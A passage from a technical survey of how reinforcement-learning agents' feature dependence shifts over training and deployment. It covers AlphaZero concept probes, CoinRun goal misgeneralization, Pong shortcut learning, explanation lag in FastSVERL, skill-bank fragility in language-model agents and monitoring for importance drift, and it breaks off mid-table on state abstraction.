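To track what a policy depends on during training, a researcher needs saved checkpoints and a fixed set of situations to test them all on. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used both. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. During a game, a search procedure uses both outputs to look ahead. Training lasted a million steps, with a checkpoint saved every thousand.

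### From material to king safety

The network's input is mostly which piece stands on which square, and a ranking of squares would mean little to a chess player. McGrath and colleagues therefore tracked concepts, which they define as formulas that turn a position into a number. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written evaluation rules. Material is a score for the pieces on the board, mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack, and king safety depends on the enemy pieces attacking squares near the king and the pawns sheltering it. For each concept, the researchers used the difference between the two sides.

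For every checkpoint, they fitted the formula

value ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

to the network's value output. The c's are the scores of six concepts, each divided by its standard deviation, and the w's are the fitted coefficients. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. All the positions came from human games, so changes in AlphaZero's own style of play could not affect the comparison.

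As an example of how a change in the coefficients matters, suppose one side is one standard deviation ahead in material and one behind in king safety. With made-up coefficients of 0.5 for material and 0 for king safety, the formula gives tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, a clear advantage. If the coefficient for king safety rises to 0.4, the formula gives tanh(0.1), or about 0.10, and the same position is nearly level.

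In the actual network, material began to predict the value at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps. Space, which measures safe squares in the centre, became predictive late and kept a fairly low coefficient. The sixth concept, a score for combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops, contributed almost nothing. In a simpler formula that used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the coefficients after 128,000 steps were close to the piece values that beginners learn.

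The order in which the concepts appeared is better evidence than the size of their coefficients. If an untrained network gives nearly every position the same value, all the coefficients start near zero and grow together as its forecasts become more decisive. The concepts also overlap, since a side with more pieces usually attacks more squares, so it is hard to separate the effects of material and mobility. The formula also describes a forecast of the result, which SVERL keeps separate from behaviour, so a rising coefficient for king safety does not show that AlphaZero had begun to choose its moves differently.

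### What, when and where

The formula does not show that the network computes king safety either, because Stockfish's rules supplied the scores. To look for the concepts inside the network, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint. Each probe tried to predict the concept from the 16,384 numbers that one layer produces, using a linear formula with a penalty for relying on many of them. The penalty keeps the probe simple, so that it has little room to work out the concept by itself. For concepts with continuous scores, they graded the probe by

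r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers plotted the scores against training step and layer. They call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what concept a probe can read, when in training it can do so, and where in the network.

Early in training, Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position could barely be read from the network with probes. The probes' score for this evaluation rose substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probes reached an r² above 0.75 after ten of the network's twenty layers. Many other concepts became more readable from around 32,000 steps, when king safety and mobility also began to help predict the value.

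In the trained network, some concepts, such as threats to pieces, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read later. The later layers may use the information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

McGrath and colleagues warn that probes measure correlation, not causation. The network may contain a different quantity that usually correlates with the concept. Testing the probe on new positions shows only that the correlation holds there too. Changing one concept while keeping the rest fixed would help, but this is rarely possible in chess. If a queen shields its king from an attack, for example, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Researchers could alter the network's internal activity directly, but this may create patterns that never occur in real positions,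 and the network may respond to them incoherently.

The probe's errors gave some idea of how the network's evaluation differed from Stockfish's. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of these, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to account for them. The probe had therefore picked up a quantity in the network that was close to Stockfish's score but also included the threat to the queen.

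### A short period of rapid change

AlphaZero's choice of moves changed at about the same time as the concepts. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted the standard first moves, advancing the king's or queen's pawn two squares, within about 30,000 steps. Four standard replies to the king's pawn opening together had 20% of the probability at the start, as expected for four moves out of twenty. Their share rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. After that, the network refined its openings slowly over hundreds of thousands of steps.

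Before seeing the measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who co-wrote the paper, compared checkpoints by studying a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He thought the network at 16,000 steps lost to the one at 32,000 because it misjudged material. The 32,000-step network, he believed, underestimated the 64,000-step network's attacks on the king, and the 128,000-step network was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. His assessment is useful support because it is based on actual play and matches the order of the coefficients. But he was looking for themes a chess player would recognise, so he could have missed a change that has no name in chess.

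McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run that began from different random parameters, and the plots matched those of the first run. The moves were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and four training runs disagreed about which to prefer:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
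| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

According to chess theory, the two replies are about equally good, so training doesn't strongly favour either. The simulated taxis trained by Gross, Betten and Spieker acted identically but differed in their sensitivities. AlphaZero's training runs produced networks with similar concepts that still chose different moves. A record of how one network's concepts developed is therefore not enough to predict another network's move in a particular position.

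### An early ranking that looks wrong

AlphaZero's concepts developed in an order that makes sense to chess players, but an industrial controller produced a more puzzling result. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained in simulation to run three air compressors for a tool factory. The version discussed here observes the pressure in the storage tank, three forecasts of demand over the next 15 seconds, and the current level of each compressor. The reward penalises energy costs, excess pressure and switching a compressor on and off too often. On one representative day of factory data, a trained agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

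Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for this agent at the end of training and for a version that had completed five training iterations. The early version depended most on the level of the first compressor, and less on pressure and the forecasts. The fully trained version depended most on pressure. They conclude that the early analysis "incorrectly identified" the compressor level as most relevant, and that feature attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned plausible control logic.

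This conclusion confuses a wrong attribution, which misdescribes what the network does, with a bad policy, which relies on the wrong things. After five iterations, the network was presumably still close to its random starting point, and a random network has to be more sensitive to some inputs than to others. If its output did depend most on the first compressor's level, the SHAP values correctly described a poor policy. The researchers suggest that the early ranking reflects noise or the network's starting parameters. That would explain why the policy was poor, but it gives no reason to think that the SHAP values misdescribed it.

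Some evidence even supports the early ranking. The ranking changed between the start and end of training, and a method that gave the same ranking at both points would fail the kind of randomization test that Huber, Limmer and André applied to saliency maps.

The early ranking could still be inaccurate. Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values on randomly generated states, some of which may never occur in the factory. The inputs may also all have had so little influence on the early network's output that their order hardly matters. Scrambling the first compressor's level, and then the pressure, would show which changes that output more. Repeating the five iterations from several random starting points would show whether the compressor level always comes first or did so by chance in one run. The researchers present the comparison only as an illustration and tried neither test.

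The mature ranking is also less consistent than their summary suggests. They write that pressure and the first forecast dominate in mature policies, and both SHAP values and gradients show this for most of the systems they tested. But in the system used for this comparison, the trained agent's SHAP values still ranked the first compressor's level above the first forecast, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all three compressor levels. Part of the early pattern may have survived training, or the two methods may measure different things.

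A developer who accepted attributions only when they looked sensible would never discover from them that a policy relies on the wrong feature. The sepsis policy's heavy dependence on the previous fluid dose was informative because it looked medically odd.

### Why the importance of a feature shifts

One cause is that networks tend to learn easy features before harder ones. In AlphaZero's case, a probe can read the number of pieces each side has directly from the input. Threats take several layers to compute, because each layer combines only neighbouring squares and a bishop can attack from across the board. McGrath and colleagues think it plausible that a network needs a basic grasp of material before it can understand mobility. Their data fit this, but material also predicts the winner very well. A network could learn it first because it is easy, because it is useful, or both, and the study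 doesn't separate these explanations.

How often a feature matters should also affect when a policy learns it. In the delivery robot's first town, one street in ten is steep, and wetness makes no difference on flat streets. If the robot chooses streets at random early in training, it learns about distance from every street but learns nothing about wetness from nine out of ten. Distance should therefore become important first, even if the robot learns equally quickly about both features from each relevant experience.

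Feature importance also changes because the training targets move. In Q-learning, the target for an action includes the network's own estimate of future reward. When the robot's best estimate at the next corner was 10, the target for turning into a lane was −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the robot then learns that the road beyond the corner is slippery when wet, and its estimate at the corner falls to 4 on rainy days, the target for the same turn on those days becomes −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. Wetness is now important for the decision to turn into the lane, even though the robot has never slipped there.

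AlphaZero's value output is trained on the results of finished games, but these targets also change during training because its opponent is a recent copy of itself. Every 1,000 steps, the newest network replaces the one generating games. An exposed king does little harm against an opponent that cannot attack, so king safety should start to predict results only once the network has learned to attack. This would explain why king safety became important later than material. McGrath and colleagues expect that the rapid gain in opening knowledge would come earlier or later if the network generating games were replaced at a different rate, but they did not test this.

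The search procedure also changes the targets. As the network learns to dismiss bad moves, the search can look further ahead in the same computing time, and the games it generates become better examples. McGrath and colleagues use this to explain Kramnik's impression that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play. To test that impression, they played checkpoints against each other from tactical and positional openings. The network at 64,000 steps was an estimated 365 rating points stronger than the one at 32,000 in tactical openings and 343 points stronger in positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123 points. The differences between tactical and positional gains are in the expected direction but small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

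Importance also shifts because a better policy leads the agent into different situations. At the start of training, AlphaZero chose its first move evenly from 20 possibilities. After a million steps, its choice was only as varied as an even choice among about seven or eight. Its later training games therefore contained far fewer positions from strange openings, and its parameters adapted to the positions that remained. The measurements used human games throughout, so this change cannot have distorted them, but it may be one reason the network itself changed.

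Finally, a small update can change an agent's action in many situations, because the same parameters determine its action in all of them. Suppose the robot's network values a left turn at 5.02 and a right turn at 5.00 on some street. An update based on experience elsewhere lowers the left turn's value to 4.99, and the robot now turns right, although it has learned nothing new about this street. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a handful of updates changed the preferred action in a surprisingly large fraction of states. They studied typical agents that learn to play Atari games and choose the action with the highest estimated value. They suggest that this churn may help learning, because it makes the agent try different actions.

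Churn can make a behaviour explanation change abruptly. When the robot's preferred turn flips, the probability of turning left falls from 1 to 0 and the Shapley values change with it, even though the underlying estimates barely moved. A difference between two checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much neighbouring checkpoints differ. One remedy is to average each feature's importance over several neighbouring checkpoints before comparing early training with late. AlphaZero's shift from material to king safety is unlikely to be churn, because it continued over tens of thousands of steps and matched how the checkpoints played.

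### Explanations that lag behind the policy

A developer who wants to watch these shifts as they happen needs explanations that update as the policy changes. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for this. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek (2025) present in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trains two additional networks to estimate them.

The first additional network estimates v(C), the policy's average output when only the features in C are known. It receives a state in which a placeholder replaces each unknown feature, and it learns to predict the policy's output for the full state. Many states look the same once some of their features are hidden, so the best prediction is the average of the policy's outputs for those states, which is v(C). The second network produces a Shapley value for every feature. It learns to make the values of the features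 in any subset C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ means that no feature is known. A final correction divides any remaining error equally among the features.

After training, the second network estimates the Shapley values for any state in a single pass. When the policy changes, both networks become outdated, but they can continue training without starting over. The lag has two stages because the network for v(C) has to catch up with the policy, and meanwhile the second network is learning from its outdated estimates.

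Old data add to the problem. Agents that learn by Q-learning usually store their experience and reuse it, so much of it comes from earlier versions of the policy, which visited different states. FastSVERL compensates by giving each stored step an importance of

π(s, a) / π_old(s, a),

where π_old is the policy that took the step. If the old policy took the action with probability 0.2 and the current one would take it with probability 0.8, the step counts four times as much. This is only an approximation, because how often an agent reaches a state depends on everything it did before. In a test on a finished agent, the correction made the estimates of v(C) more accurate, but fresh data from the final policy gave better results still.

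Beechey and Şimşek used a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, to test how well the explanations keep up with the agent as it learns. They trained an agent and the two explanation networks together and explained the agent's predictions of its return. In separate runs, they updated the explanation networks 1, 2, 10 or 50 times for every update of the agent. The game is small enough that they could compute the exact Shapley values throughout training and compare them with the estimates.

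The error was low at the start in every case because the untrained agent's predictions hardly depended on the features and the untrained explanation network happened to produce values near zero. With 1 or 2 updates per policy update, the error then rose sharply when the agent's return was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low throughout. Other tests, including some in a tiny grid world with 2 features and 7 states, gave similar results. However, the number of updates made little difference to the error when the explanations were of behaviour in the grid world. Beechey and Şimşek suggest that errors there were already small and may have come from the old data.

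The explanations are least accurate while the policy is changing fastest, which is when a developer monitoring the agent would most want to consult them. When a feature becomes important, the explanation could still describe the earlier policy for a while. The developer could also mistake an error in the explanation for a change in feature importance.

Ten updates may not be enough for a large agent. The researchers could measure the error only because 53 states are few enough to compute an exact answer. They also ran FastSVERL on versions of Mastermind with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where both explanation networks stabilized after roughly a million updates or fewer. But those agents had finished training, so the networks didn't have to keep up with a changing policy. The networks may also have stabilized on inaccurate results, because the second may have learned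 to reproduce the errors of the first.

Keeping the explanations up to date may also take more training in larger environments. In another set of tests, the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy rose with the number of states and depended little on the number of features. Beechey and Şimşek expect the lag to be smaller for algorithms that limit how much the policy can change in one update, but the agents in their joint training test used ordinary deep Q-learning, which has no such limit. If nobody needs the explanations immediately, it is safer to save checkpoints and explain each one separately, because the explanation networks then have a fixed policy to learn from and the developer can train them for as long as necessary.

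### Following the learning process itself

Other methods examine the signals that drive learning rather than the features. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn to attack simulated computer networks. They track how the agents' value estimates change, how large the errors in those estimates are, and which stored experiences the learning algorithm reuses most often. They argue that explanations of a finished policy miss problems that arise during training, such as an agent settling too early on a narrow tactic. An agent may also repeat an action that earns reward without advancing the attack, which would look like progress on a graph of total reward.

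REVEAL-IT, a method that Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe in *REVEAL-IT*, examines the parameters. It is meant for agents that practise a series of simpler tasks before attempting a hard one. After each round of practice, it draws the policy network as a diagram and marks the connections whose parameters changed. It also measures progress on the task:

progress = expected return after the update − expected return before it.

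A second network learns to predict this progress from the diagram, and its predictions help determine which tasks the agent practises next. Another network identifies the changes that matter most for the agent's success, using the parts of the policy network that are active when the agent is tested.

REVEAL-IT can therefore indicate which practice tasks were useful and which parts of the network they changed. For example, it could show the delivery robot's owner that a week of driving in the hills improved the robot's results and changed a certain group of connections. To find out whether the robot now relies more on wetness or on slope, the owner would still have to vary those two features and compare how they affect the robot's choices before and after that week.

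## How feature importance changes after training

After training ends, the environment may change while the policy stays the same. The agent may also collect notes and skills that alter how it acts, or its developer may replace the underlying model. All three can change what the agent appears to depend on, but the policy itself changes only in some cases.

### Features that always went together

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent has to learn skills that work on levels it has never seen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The researchers then moved the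 coin to random places within reach. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

To see why training allowed this, suppose the agent's tendency to go right depends on

a × (direction of the coin) + b × (direction of the level's end),

where a direction is +1 for right and −1 for left. In training both directions are +1, so the sum is always a + b. A policy with a = 1 and b = 0 follows the coin, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 runs to the end, but they take the same actions and earn the same reward. If the coin lies behind the agent, the sum is −1 for the coin follower and +1 for the other.

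Moving the coin exposed the agent's existing dependence on the end of the level. The training data could not have revealed it, because in every training level an agent that follows the coin acts the same as one that heads for the end. An attribution method that considers only realistic combinations of features cannot distinguish the two on these levels either. SVERL, for example, would give the coin and the end equal Shapley values whichever one the agent followed, because knowing where one is reveals where the other is.

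An agent that runs to the end could be heading for the wall or simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Its value function, however, forecast the highest reward when the agent was just left of the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to the forecast. The agent's policy and value function had therefore come to rely on different substitutes for the coin, so an explanation of the forecast would have misdescribed the agent's movements.

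The coin may still have a slight influence on the agent. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels without seeking it out. A crude program that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. However, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often.

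When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of those levels, as the crude program did, it loses the reward in roughly 0.9% of all training levels (0.02 × 0.45). A developer would hardly notice this loss in the average score, but it was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

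Agents in other games needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the learning algorithm. The researchers expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to detect or provide more frequent feedback.

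Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong thing, from a loss of competence. Their formal test compares the probability of the agent's path under two assumptions: that it is pursuing some reward, and that it is following a rule with no aim. In a small grid world, they moved the goal and examined a path to the goal's old position. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 if the agent was pursuing a reward and 30 if it was following an aimless rule, which makes the path about eight million times more probable for an agent with a goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the aimless rule. The researchers say this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

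### A paddle that stood in for the ball

A similar dependence went unnoticed for years in Pong, one of the simplest Atari games. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so the paddle's position shows the ball's height almost as well as the ball itself does.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents playing Pong had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. When the opponent was made invisible but played on as before, an agent that had scored highly could no longer even catch the ball. Its importance maps had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that plays properly.

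An earlier saliency map, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), suggested instead that a strong Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. The researchers concluded that the agent had adapted to one predictable opponent. That was a good guess, but the map did not show which feature of the opponent's play the agent was using, and finding that out required changing the game.

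When the opponent is hidden, the agent may fail simply because it has never seen a screen with one paddle. A variant called LazyEnemy avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so each screen looks fairly normal even though the paddle no longer follows the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) implement this by reading the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory. Whenever the value shows that the ball is heading for the agent, their software overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. Agents play worse in this variant too, which makes it much more convincing that they rely on the opponent's paddle.

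Delfosse and colleagues could also correct the problem. Their own agents first list the objects on the screen, then compute relations such as the vertical distance between two of them, and finally choose an action with a decision tree. A person can see in the tree that the agent is using a relation involving the opponent's paddle, and can remove that relation before training the agent again. Someone has to supply the relations in advance, and in these experiments the agents were given the objects' positions instead of having to detect them.

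### Easier games, worse play

Blüml and colleagues extended the idea to more than 30 Atari games. Most of their changes make a game easier or leave it about as hard as before. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the easier version all the cars have stopped. In Space Invaders, the shields move sideways by one or three pixels, which players often don't notice. The researchers measured the effect on each agent by

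change = [(new score − random score in new version) − (old score − random score in old version)] / |old score − random score in old version|,

so −100% means that the agent has become no better than random play.

In a comparison of 15 games, every type of image-based agent scored much lower on most of the altered versions than on the originals. Even IMPALA, the type that held up best, lost more than half its score on 10 of them. About 130 people also each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Their scores rose on the altered versions of 13 games and fell on two, including Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

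These results show that agents can score well in training by relying on details that a human player would consider irrelevant. But the comparison exaggerates the difference between agents and people. The researchers chose the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. The human players also played the altered version last, after more practice, and could adapt as they played, while the agents' parameters were frozen.

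A lower score also doesn't always mean that the agent relied on a substitute like the opponent's paddle. An agent that fails on a road full of stationary cars may have learned to judge gaps from moving traffic, which is the right thing to do in the original game. It has never had to choose an action on a road like this. The Pong result is more informative because the researchers identified a specific feature, explained why it was useful in training and altered only that feature. For most of the other games, they know that the agent depended on something they changed, but not how the agent used it.

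Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image were unaffected by colour changes. Those that used a decision tree lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. They still did badly on many changes to how a game worked, so readable inputs did not stop agents from relying on patterns specific to their training.

### Agents that collect skills

Some language-model agents keep a bank of skills, which are short written instructions drawn from earlier attempts. A household agent might store the advice to heat food before putting it on the table. The harness puts these instructions in the prompt, so they are part of what the policy observes. As with road wetness, one can ask how much the policy's decisions depend on them.

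Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, studied four methods that develop the skill bank and the policy together. Training alternates between improving the policy with the current bank and revising the bank, and tends to keep only revisions that help the current policy. The final policy and bank therefore suit each other. In use, however, people or software may edit the bank much more often than anyone retrains the policy. The researchers simulated such edits by having another language model, GPT-4o, make five kinds of change to the bank.

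| Change | What happens to the bank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Same advice in other words | "Check the item first" becomes "Start by checking the item" |
| Incomplete advice | A step disappears or irrelevant text is added | "Heat the item, then place it" becomes "Place the item" |
| Misleading advice | A wrong strategy replaces the right one | "Cool the item first" becomes "Skip cooling" |
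| Changed collection | Skills are added, deleted or swapped for other versions | A new skill joins the bank |
| Removal | The whole bank disappears | The agent works without skills |

The first three changes altered only the text of the skills. The agent still received the same skills for each task, so a different choice of skills could not explain the result. The tests covered household tasks, online shopping, science experiments, web navigation and competition mathematics. The finished agents' success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

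| Method and task | Original bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| SkillRL, shopping | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 |
| ReSkill, science | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 |
| ReSkill, household | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| Evolving-RL, web navigation | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 |
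| ARISE, mathematics | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

The most damaging of the three text changes lowered performance by 4.9 to 12.6 percentage points, which was 52% to 93% of the gain from the bank. In three rows, rewording that kept the meaning lowered performance more than either incomplete or misleading advice did. These policies depended on the exact wording of their skills as well as on the meaning.

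Feng and colleagues also traced how this dependence grew. They took successive checkpoints of each policy and tested them all with the finished bank and the same altered copies of it, so only the policy differed. These are the success rates for SkillRL on household tasks:

| Training step | Original bank | Reworded | No bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 21.7% |
| 60 | 71.2% | 65.4% | 61.4% |
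| 90 | 88.8% | 77.6% | 73.3% |

At the start of training, the bank lowered the agent's success, and rewording it made no real difference. By the end, the bank raised success by about 15 points, and rewording it lowered success by 11. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time can lose at most 5 points, so the loss could grow just because the agent succeeds more often. But the share of its success that survived rewording also fell, from about 110% to 92% and then 87%. The loss from at least one of the three text changes rose significantly during training in five of the six settings, all except online shopping.

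Feng and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. If training always keeps the bank that works best for the current policy, and the candidates include every possible rewording, then no rewording can improve on the final bank. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, but real methods try only a few candidates, and the result doesn't determine how much a rewording will hurt. In the experiments, no text change improved a finished agent by more than chance variation. This fits the prediction but doesn't show that joint development is the cause, since a policy trained with a fixed bank might become just as dependent on its wording. The experiments didn't test that possibility, because the only separately trained agent used for comparison had no skills at all.

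Each setting also uses only one training run of a fairly small model, with four or seven billion parameters. The two ReSkill banks contain only seven and eight skills, so a single unlucky rewording could affect many tasks. In the science setting, success with the reworded bank was 47.0% at step 180, 2.7% at step 240 and 40.1% at step 300, which looks more like an erratic policy than a steadily growing dependence. A language model made the edits by following instructions, and real changes to a skill bank may be milder or more severe.

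The researchers report that checkpoints that lose more without the bank also lose more when its contents are corrupted, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over 32 checkpoints. The connection is plausible, but they calculate both losses from the same success rate with the original bank, so an error in that rate shifts both losses together and inflates the correlation. These figures are also all based on success, which would count as an outcome in SVERL. An edit to a skill may change how an agent does a task without changing whether it succeeds, and these figures would not show that change.

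### When the developer replaces the model

The household results also suggest that giving an agent a new model can change whether its existing skill bank helps or hurts. The same instructions lowered the untrained model's success rate from 21.7% to 5.2% and raised the trained model's from 73.3% to 88.8%. Two commercial versions of a model will differ in other ways than two checkpoints from one training run, but a developer can't assume that instructions that helped the old version will help the new one.

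To find out how the importance of particular features differs between versions, a developer can vary those features independently and record each version's choices. Suppose a shopping agent has to pick one of two listings, and its choices fit the rule

score = r × stars − p × price + f × (1 if listed first, otherwise 0),

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The developer shows each version many pairs with random ratings, prices and positions, then estimates r, p and f. The following numbers are made up, and prices are in dollars.

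| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (stars) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| p (price) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| f (listed first) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance of choosing the first of two identical products | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| Price difference that cancels the advantage of being first | $5 | $5 | $10 |

Versions 2 and 3 both favour the first of two identical products more strongly than version 1 does. But version 2 reacts twice as strongly to everything, including price, so it will still pay only $5 more for the product in the first position. In version 3, position has become more important relative to price. A developer who tested only identical products could not tell these two changes apart, but the difference would matter a great deal to a seller.

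The developer needs to randomize the products' positions. If the shop always lists the cheaper product first, a version that looks for low prices can behave exactly like one that takes whatever comes first. The developer should also keep the prompt and the harness the same, or the comparison will mix their effects with the model's. Because the choices are partly random, the comparison also needs enough trials. Distinguishing 62% from 73% takes about 290 choices from each version at the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

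### Detecting a change

Such experiments work well for a planned update, but an environment or a skill bank can change without notice. One way to detect this is to keep a running permutation score. After each decision, the software replaces one feature with a value from its recent records, measures how far the policy's output moves, and calls this distance d. It then updates the feature's importance I by

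I ← (1 − λ)I + λd,

where λ sets how quickly old decisions stop counting. The method takes in the stream of observations and the policy, and puts out a current importance for each feature. It raises an alarm when a score moves too far from its reference value.

The delivery robot with policy B brakes mainly for near obstacles on wet roads. In the first town, swapping the road reading changes the braking probability by 0.8 in a quarter of decisions and not at all in the rest, so the road's score averages 0.2. With λ at 0.01, chance alone makes the score fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.025. An alarm that sounds whenever the score is at least 0.05 from its average would be on about 4% of the time when nothing had changed. Raising the threshold to 0.1 would make false alarms very rare, but the alarm would usually miss shifts much smaller than 0.1.

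If the robot moves to the rainy town, the road's score approaches 0.07. Once the recent records come from the new town, the score takes about 150 decisions to cross the higher threshold. Reducing λ to 0.001 would cut the fluctuations to about 0.008 and make the lower threshold safe, but detection would take about 500 decisions. These figures assume each decision is independent of the last. A robot on a long wet street encounters similar situations one after another, so its scores would fluctuate more and cause more false alarms.

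The robot's policy did not change when it moved, so the alarm alone isn't enough to tell what happened. A second score, computed on a saved set of situations with fixed replacement values, would help because it can change only if the policy does. If the first score changes and the second doesn't, the cause is probably the new town.

Shapley values often take too much computation to recalculate after every decision. An alternative is to monitor something simpler, such as the distribution of the inputs or the success rate, and recompute the feature importances only when that changes. However, a change in an input that the policy ignores, such as the colour of the parcels, would trigger a needless recomputation. An update that changes what the policy bases its decisions on, but not how often it succeeds, would not trigger one, even though a new explanation is needed.

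Comparing results task by task can reveal changes that an average success rate almost completely hides. In Feng and colleagues' test of a shopping agent, rewording the agent's skills lowered success by only 0.9 percentage points, or about 5 tasks in 500. But the outcome changed on 16.8% of the tasks, about 84 of them, because nearly as many went from failure to success as from success to failure. Two runs with the original skill bank differed on 8.1% of tasks by chance alone.

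A detector of importance shifts would not have caught the failure in CoinRun, because the features the agent depended on never changed. The coin had little or no influence on its movements before or after the researchers moved it. A reward monitor would have raised an alarm once the agent began to miss coins, and an input monitor could have raised one sooner, at the first level where the coin was not beside the wall.

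## How policies come to decide through abstractions

The delivery robot groups very different streets together when it estimates whether a route will fail. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) describes abstraction as the ability to selectively ignore irrelevant details. Which details are irrelevant depends on what the agent must still get right. An agent that only has to pick the best action can ignore far more than one that has to predict where each action leads.

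### What an abstraction can merge

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state to a group. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), an agent that sees only the group cannot tell s₁ from s₂. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranged the known types by how much information they preserve. The table shows three of them. R is the expected reward for one step, P(s, a, x) is the probability that action a leads from state s to group x, and Q* is the action-value if the agent follows an optimal policy afterwards.

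| What the abstraction preserves | When it may merge s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|
| The environment's dynamics | R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(s₁, a, x) = P(s₂, a, x) for every action a and group x |
| The action values | Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a |
| The best action | One and the same action is best in both |

The conditions get weaker from top to bottom. Two states with the same dynamics offer the same future rewards, so their action values are equal, and states with equal action values have the same best action. Neither inference works in reverse. The full scheme has five types, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes it as an exhaustive list of the types researchers had proposed by then.

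Suppose the robot can turn left or right at each of four crossings. To keep the numbers simple, there is no penalty for taking longer and no discount on later rewards.

| Crossing | Left | Right | Q* of left | Q* of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
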